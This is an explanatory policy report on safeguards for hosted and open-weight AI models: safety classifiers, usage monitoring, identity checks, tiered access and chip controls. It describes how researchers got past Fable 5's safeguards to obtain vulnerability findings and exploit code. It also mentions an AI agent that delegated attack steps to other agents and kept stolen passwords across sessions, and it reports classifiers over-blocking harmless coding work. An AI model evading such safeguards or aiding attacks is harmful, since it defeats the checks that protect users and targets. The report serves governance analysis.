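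The retain loss protects only the abilities that appear in its sample of ordinary text, which is a problem for small languages. If the developer's sample contains no Faroese, nothing in the objective stops the model's Faroese from getting worse, and the people who want to improve it start from a weaker model. They also have to check the model's other languages. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful fine-tuning in one language weakened refusals in all of them, so a fault introduced in Faroese might also appear in English.

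Specialists may need a model to refuse different requests from those the developer chose. A doctor asking about a lethal dose, for example, may need a cautious answer where a general model would refuse. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a way to train a model from a written safety policy for medicine, law or finance, and reports that the method made a model safer in each field while largely preserving its medical ability. RefusalGuard protects the parts of a model's internal activity that govern refusals while the user fine-tunes the model. Both methods depend on the user's cooperation.

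A law could instead require developers to test what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. OpenAI did run such tests before it published gpt-oss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company fine-tuned versions of the models for harmful uses and reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A developer can argue for release on these grounds even if users can remove the refusals, but the argument becomes harder to make as open-weight models grow more capable.

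## Usage monitoring and safety classifiers

A company that hosts a model can use safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, but it also runs safety classifiers during each conversation, searches stored traffic for patterns of misuse, takes action against accounts, and retrains its classifiers when somebody reports a way around them. If Anthropic published the weights, copies run by others would keep the trained refusals but lack the other safeguards.

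### What Fable 5's classifiers block

The classifiers check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory, so an attached document can trigger a block. They can stop an answer partway through. They cover offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and a few tasks in advanced AI development.

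Cybersecurity is hard to screen because attackers and defenders often need the same help. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use* includes penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users.
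- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly helps defenders. The classifiers should allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- *Benign use* includes debugging and installing security patches. Any block here is probably a false positive.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests. It sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, and it calls the band of probably harmless requests they block a *safety margin*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more dangerous requests that look innocent. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers usually gains only something unlikely to do harm.

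According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and some users may be affected much more than the average suggests. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints a day after the launch that the model was refusing harmless questions. Even after the August 2026 improvements, Anthropic advised against using the model for professional biology research.

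The weaker model that answers blocked requests in Anthropic's apps is now Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Companies that build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves.

When flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, false positives do less harm because a person with a harmless question still gets an answer. This makes a wide safety margin easier to justify. Fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task or has adequate safeguards of its own.

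Some of Fable 5's safeguards originally worked without the user's knowledge. Anthropic made them visible after a backlash in June 2026, but warned that users can more easily work around a safeguard they can see. Keeping the visible safeguards robust would therefore mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

### The repair of June 2026

The export control directive that took Fable 5 offline followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed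 only routine defensive work.

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic nevertheless trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic knew this technique when it trained the classifier, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily, a technology news site, described cases in which Fable 5 switched to the weaker model when asked to find unused code. Words such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, could trigger a block if they appeared in a project's files. The fix thus disrupted programmers' work to close a bypass that, by Anthropic's own account, had revealed nothing dangerous. It may still have been worth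 it to them if it helped to get the model back.

The August update to the biology classifier went in the other direction. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The update reached Anthropic's own products first and was due to reach most of the cloud platforms that sell Fable 5 later. Even a hosted model can therefore temporarily have different safeguards on different platforms.

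### Scoring the severity of a bypass

When the Amazon report arrived, the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic is now drafting a severity score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four parts:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth* measures how many targets or kinds of attack it works on.
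- *Ease of weaponisation* measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. In Anthropic's published draft, assessors can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores.

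Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it before anyone else would have been serious, but today the same bypass would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw. Capability gain is similar to *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The same comparison with existing tools matters when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights.

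The Amazon technique would probably also score zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Yet the US government treated the technique as grounds for export controls. A shared score might prevent such disagreements, but a government has reason to be wary of a score given by the company selling the model.

The score is also most useful to someone who can act on it. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to start adding protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The publisher of an open-weight model could score a bypass the same way but couldn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

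### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests if misuse is rare. As an illustration, suppose that a provider receives one million requests, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones:

$$10\times 0.99=9.9\qquad\qquad 999{,}990\times 0.005\approx 5{,}000$$

The classifier catches about ten malicious requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is malicious. A better catch rate would hardly change this, because there are only ten malicious requests to catch. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

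Whether 5,000 mistakes are too many depends on what the ten requests could do. A provider might reasonably accept them to stop someone from making a biological weapon, but not to stop ten people from writing spam. The mistakes also mainly affect people whose work resembles the misuse, such as virologists and security researchers.

A provider needs more evidence to act against an account than to send a question to a weaker model. Redirecting 5,000 harmless questions is a nuisance, but closing 5,000 accounts to stop ten people would be wildly out of proportion. In the same example, a second check that wrongly confirmed only 1% of the harmless requests it received would reduce the 5,000 mistakes to 50. The reduction would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

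### Looking for patterns in the logs

A classifier that examines each request separately can miss a plan spread over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a defender, but together they might point to an attack, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports.

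*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites one such attack, against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic described in September. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

To find such patterns, a provider has to store traffic temporarily and compare it across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. A person can then confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. The analysis can help the provider stop an ongoing attack, but it can't take back answers already given.

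The provider can then restrict or close the account. It can also use what it knows about an account to decide how to treat later requests. Anthropic has been adding "account trust signals" to the safeguards on Opus 5, partly to block fewer legitimate requests. Customers who think a safeguard was wrongly applied can appeal.

### Who holds the conversations

Log analysis requires storing what users write, which may include medical records, legal advice or unpublished research. As of December 2026, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers prompts and answers on Fable 5 and its successors, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

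Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even if the customer has a contract under which Anthropic normally stores nothing. Since most flags may be false alarms, many of the conversations Anthropic keeps longest could be innocent.

Some customers won't let their data be kept for even 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the rule. Banks and hospitals may also have legal duties that limit who can hold their data. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with systems that search conversations automatically without letting their own staff read them. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026, and OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August.

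| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who can read them | Who receives an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Approved reviewers, after a flag | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, under its own encryption keys if it chooses | The customer's staff | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys that the customer controls | The customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |

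OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse. The company keeps these so that staff can review and report them, as the law requires.

Sending alerts to the customer works well if a thief is using an employee's password or an agent is exceeding its instructions. It works less well if the customer's own management is behind the misuse, because somebody outside the organisation then has to act. OpenAI can use the type and severity of an alert to decide whether to act against a customer, but its staff can't see the conversation unless the customer shares it.

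These systems also need technical guarantees that nobody can secretly read the data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes encryption and confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't inspect. *Attestation*, a signed statement from a chip about its identity, software or state, would let outsiders check that the chip was running the promised software. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

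Another approach is to study usage only in aggregate. Anthropic's tool Clio extracts general trends from conversations and omits private details. For this kind of study, Anthropic requires a minimum group size for any result and gives employees no access to the conversations. The results can show that a new kind of misuse is spreading, but they don't identify the accounts responsible.

Private customers get less protection than businesses. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations, and Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Users of these plans who want to be certain that no company stores their conversations have a good reason to run an open-weight model at home.

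### What inference hosts do

An inference host can use the same methods to monitor how its customers use an open-weight model. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes how AI services require users to sign in, limit their usage and restrict access to particular models. The paper also identifies 513 open-source projects that exploit free AI services. If a request comes through one of these projects, the host may not know who sent it.

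The hosts Together AI and Fireworks AI also restrict how customers may use their services, according to ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms. Together AI keeps its restrictions in a separate policy, which it can change without amending its main terms. Fireworks AI forbids customers from benchmarking its service against competitors', a rule that seems to protect the company more than the public. These terms don't show how closely either company monitors its traffic.

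Amazon and Google already monitor the use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Pogorelec reports that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's systems. A company hosting OpenAI's gpt-oss could monitor its use in a similar way. But Anthropic can make monitoring a condition of offering Claude, while a host can download gpt-oss without promising OpenAI that it will monitor use.

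*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that hosts could limit the loss of privacy by using an automated system that keeps and inspects particular logs only after a highly precise check finds signs of certain kinds of misuse. This would be harder when customers rent the hardware and run the model themselves, and might require advances in confidential computing.

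A host's own classifiers are especially useful when customers fine-tune their models, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals but restrictions on the host's platform can survive it. At Fireworks AI, fine-tuned models account for 95% of the text processed, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, but Ansari found the methods reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too capable. A host that fears losing customers to a less strict competitor has a reason not to cooperate.

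A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could log and screen its employees' requests to guard against stolen passwords and AI agents that act in unintended ways, without letting an outside company hold its data. This monitoring would not stop a criminal who ran the model at home, because the criminal could switch it off.

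## Identity verification and tiered access

Closing an account for misuse achieves little if its owner can open another under a different name. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users to prove who they are, and they reserve some capabilities for vetted people and organisations. Under *tiered access*, users get different models, or different safeguards around the same model, depending on what the provider knows about them. This works only while users have to go through the provider to use the model, so tiered access is a centrally controlled safeguard.

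### Four steps of a check

Suppose a company tests its clients' networks by trying to break into them, and one of its engineers wants Claude to write working attack code. The engineer first shows an identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards as acceptable if they are physical originals and unexpired. A genuine document shows that a government has a record of a person with that name, but not what the person intends to do. It doesn't always establish nationality either, since many countries issue driving licences to foreign residents.

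The engineer may then have to take a live selfie. If it matches the photo on the document, the document probably belongs to the engineer. But the match shows only who took the selfie, and someone else may be using the account a week later. OpenAI reduces this risk in its security programme by requiring individual members to register a hardware key, a small physical device for signing in, and by disabling password sign-in. This prevents a thief from signing in with a stolen password, but the owner can still lend the key to a friend.

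OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes checking an organisation against business or tax records, and the applicant may have to show that they have authority to act for it. Such records can confirm that a firm exists, but a front company can have valid records too. This may be why Anthropic expects a small testing firm without better-known credentials to have a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

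Finally, the provider decides whether the work justifies a particular tier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity documents help only with the first, so providers rely heavily on promises for the other two. Anthropic, for example, asks in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. If a team broke that promise, Anthropic would probably find out only from its logs or from the victim.

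### Tiers for security work

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which loosen the cybersecurity safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, stay in place. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, description of the work, account security |
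| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Also evidence of past security work, staff background checks and tighter controls |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware key |
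| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

Daybreak Red also gives access to models OpenAI built for security work. The newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI at first offered it to only a few customers because of concerns that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

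In May 2026, OpenAI showed how its earlier tiers affected responses to requests about a vulnerability that was already public. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused to write code that exploits it. When the user was an approved defender, the same model wrote the code and a set of instructions, but it offered only defensive help when told to try the code on a live target. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it on a local test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable, so the tiers mostly controlled which requests the model refused. Users of an open-weight model can remove refusals themselves by fine-tuning it.

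Tiers let a provider give defenders access that it would otherwise have to deny to everyone, but approval has drawbacks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Members must by default let Anthropic retain their data. Approval also may not lift the safeguards on the best model. Daybreak Blue, for example, leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra in place.

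### Tiers for biology

Biologists have fewer options. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, the model still routed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and the company promised trusted access for researchers. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program existed by September.

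OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant organisation to have a research purpose that fits its mission and a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. The organisation has to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. The organisation therefore does much of the policing, and it knows its staff better than OpenAI does. A university with a biosafety office can probably take this on more easily than a new company with four employees.

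This tier covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, only to eligible institutions (OpenAI, *Request access*).

### Customers who come through a cloud provider

Anthropic vets businesses that want access to a security tier, even if they use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer creates an Anthropic account, runs a command that proves control of the cloud account, and applies through Anthropic's portal. On one of Google's services, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can join there.

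These steps identify the company and its administrator, but not everyone who might send a request through the company's software. Anthropic therefore bars approved companies from building products that let their own customers prompt the model with the loosened safeguards, and OpenAI bans reselling or passing on Daybreak access.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order followed the Amazon report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

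The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It suspended both models for all users the same day, while its other models stayed available. The company objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. A French engineer living permanently in Boston could thus have qualified for access, while a French colleague visiting for a week could not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed evidence of citizenship or residence, which an internet address would not provide and a driving licence may not.

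Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough for business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that requests also reach a model through internal tools and autonomous agents. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 through such a tool without having an Anthropic account, so each business would have had to check its own staff as well.

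The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rule on releases to foreigners within the US exempts compiled software, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

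On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. As a result, Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first, to selected US organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

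Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order in Congress in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had not needed a review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

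The order to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 depended on a nationality check that didn't exist, so the shutdown also cut off every American. If the model really had been too dangerous for foreigners to use, shutting it down within hours would still have been a success for central control. A legislator who wants to restrict access by nationality needs to give providers time to build a check and decide whether a business customer may vouch for its staff. The exemption of 26 June avoided both problems by naming organisations and letting in their foreign employees.

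More notice would have helped Anthropic, but the company would still have had to collect citizenship or residence documents from a vast number of people who had done nothing suspicious. The publisher of an open-weight model has no accounts to check, so more notice would not have helped it.

### Fake accounts

Some users have strong reasons to hide who they are. One reason is *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of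 Claude distillation*.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of an even larger campaign, with 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company can often identify such accounts only after substantial distillation has occurred. The modest usage per account probably explains the delay. The first campaign averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account and the second 1,160, which a busy programmer could also produce, so the pattern shows up only when someone connects the accounts.

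These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. They don't show how many of the accounts, if any, had passed a document check. Anthropic requires that check only for certain uses, so the campaigns are better evidence of weak ordinary sign-up than of failed document checks.

A document check for every account would have made the campaigns more expensive. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* described a looser limit when the scheme began, of one organisation every 90 days. Under a one-account limit, someone who wanted 24,000 verified accounts would need documents from 24,000 people. A lab might pay people to lend their documents, or send its requests through a verified company with many users. The second method would be cheaper,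 and the provider would have to detect it from the traffic.

Some people also conceal their location and purpose. Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who did this while using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*).

### Who is shut out

Both companies refuse digital identity cards, expired documents and temporary paper ones, so people whose only current identification is on a phone can't pass, nor can people waiting for a replacement card. People who work alone can reach only the lowest security tier at either company, however skilled they are. OpenAI's biology tier is closed to amateurs without an institution.

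Access can also depend on a person's country. OpenAI supports its API only in listed countries and may block accounts used elsewhere. It also accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether a Russian passport would rule out its holder regardless of where they lived. If so, a researcher who has emigrated might be unable to use the same tools as their new colleagues.

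Errors can shut out people who meet all the requirements. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reported completing every step but being rejected with no way to retry. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, another user said they lost approved access because of a technical fault, then failed the new check, and support staff could not override the result. Both reports come from the users themselves and don't show how common such errors are. OpenAI confirms that nobody can manually override a result, though some applicants may get a retry or an appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and has a form for people who still can't verify their identity.

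Anyone who fails a check can usually keep using the standard models. A web developer may hardly notice the difference, but the standard models may block much of the work of a virologist or an independent security researcher. An open-weight model is an obvious alternative for these researchers, and for a criminal who fails the same check.

### Proving something without giving a name

Identity checks create sensitive records. Persona, a verification company, holds the documents and selfies of Anthropic's users, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Cryptography can let users prove a single fact, such as being over 18 or belonging to a group of approved researchers, without revealing their identity to the provider.

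One method is the *blind signature*, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. An issuer, such as a government office or a professional body, signs a digital token without seeing its contents:

1. The user's device picks a random serial number, converts it into a number $m$ and disguises $m$ with a second random number $r$.
2. The issuer checks the user's documents and signs the disguised number.
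3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on $m$.
4. The user gives the serial number and the signature to the provider. The provider verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and rejects any serial number it has already seen.

In the RSA signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after division by $N$. The device sends $m r^e$, and the issuer signs it by raising it to the power $d$:

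$$(m\,r^{e})^{d}\equiv m^{d}\,r \pmod N$$

The device divides the result by $r$ and gets $m^d$, the issuer's signature on $m$. Because the issuer saw only the disguised number, it can't recognise the token later, even if it compares records with the provider. The issuer can use one key for adults and another for approved researchers, so the key shows which fact the issuer has checked. Newer systems use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement about a signed document without showing it, for instance that the birth date on it is before a certain day.

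If most eligible users had held a credential proving US citizenship or residence in June 2026, Anthropic could have kept serving them without learning their names. Users would still have had to get the credential from an issuer, and people without accepted documents would have had the same trouble doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic also currently refuse mobile driving licences, although these are a natural place to store such credentials.

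Anonymity makes bans harder to enforce, because if a provider can't tell that two tokens belong to the same person, a banned user can return with a new one. A compromise is to give each person a fixed pseudonym at each provider. Anthropic could then look for patterns across one user's conversations and ban that user permanently, while OpenAI would see the same person under a different pseudonym. The user could still lend the credential to somebody else, and the user's conversations might reveal their identity. Pseudonyms are also a poor fit for the higher security tiers, where the provider wants to know whose systems the user is testing and whom to hold responsible.

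### Gated downloads

A credential of either kind works only if somebody refuses access to people who don't have one. The provider of a hosted model does this at every sign-in, while the developer or sharing site for an open-weight model can do it once, before the download. The program that later runs the model doesn't need to check for a credential, and if it did, the user could choose another program.

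*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes tiers of access that regulators would administer. Anyone could download models meant for learning, even anonymously. Developers could require registration and identity checks for more capable research models, and offer some of them as gated downloads. The most capable models would not be downloadable. The proposal accepts that anyone who receives a gated download can pass it on.

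In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files publicly. Anyone could then download them without applying to Meta or accepting its terms. A developer could give each approved recipient a slightly different copy, which might help trace a leak, but the leaked copies would still work.

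## Controls built into chips

A leaked model still needs chips to run. Governments may be able to control these chips, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

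Researchers have proposed chips that can report their location, count the operations they perform, stop working when a licence runs out, or be switched off remotely. Most of these proposals are meant to prevent chip smuggling or the secret training of large models. They would only indirectly affect people who download a finished model.

### Location verification

Satellite positioning is fairly easy to fake, so many proposals measure how quickly a chip replies to a message:

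1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that the manufacturer put into it, and returns the result.
3. The server verifies the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts half of that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Suppose the signed reply takes 8 milliseconds there and back. Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, so the limit is

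$$\frac{0.008\ \text{s}}{2}\times 300{,}000\ \text{km/s}=1{,}200\ \text{km}$$

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of this speed, which reduces the distance to about 800 km if the whole route is fibre. The chip is probably even closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip needs some time to sign.

If the server is in Singapore, this reply shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, since even light would need 17 milliseconds for that round trip. The same reply to a server in Seoul would prove much less, because Beijing and Shanghai are both within 1,200 km of Seoul. Using several servers can narrow the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to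 identify the country, except near a border.

A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a reply from Shenzhen travel faster than light.

A stolen key defeats the method because any computer with the key can produce the signature that the server checks. A smuggler who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer within 8 milliseconds while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer in Singapore would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for a reply, and the delay would reveal that the chip was not in Singapore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting this key as the main security problem.

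*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

### Metering of computation

Some laws depend on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers to report these figures. A meter in the chip could let them check:

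1. A counter in the chip records each operation.
2. At set times, the chip signs the total with its private key.
3. The owner sends the signed total to the regulator.
4. The regulator adds up the totals from all the chips that took part in a training run.

The last step is difficult because training is spread across many chips. Training gpt-oss-120b, for example, took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would occupy 10,000 chips for about nine days. Each chip's meter would record only nine days of ordinary work, so the regulator would also have to know which chips were used together and avoid counting the same work twice.

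Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against cheating, because the counters were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

### Expiring licences

The chip licences described earlier turn the meter into a limit. The exchange between chip and issuer works roughly like this:

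1. The chip generates a random number.
2. The operator passes it to the licence issuer, over a network or by hand.
3. The issuer signs the number together with an allowance of computation.
4. The chip verifies the signature against the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer built in, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

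The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old licence or copying one from another chip. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the circuit that verifies a licence needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. A manufacturer could spread 10,000 of these circuits across a chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so that disabling one would achieve little. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

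Another design would let an unlicensed chip keep running at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells a similar product, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a chip they own.

### Remote switch-off

The simplest off-switch is a signed command addressed to a specific chip, which verifies the signature and disables itself. But an owner who expects the command can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network.

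Petrie's design avoids this by working like a dead man's switch. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so the licence issuer can switch it off by declining to renew the licence. Disconnecting the chip also stops it, because no renewal can arrive. A government could also tie the switch to location, so that a chip would lose some or all of its functions without proof of where it was.

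### When the key holder refuses, errs or disappears

| Mechanism | Who holds the signing key | If that party refuses | If it errs | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip, with a key the manufacturer vouches for; a verifier runs the servers | The owner can't prove where the chip is | An honest owner looks like a smuggler, or a smuggler passes | Checks end, but the chip keeps working |
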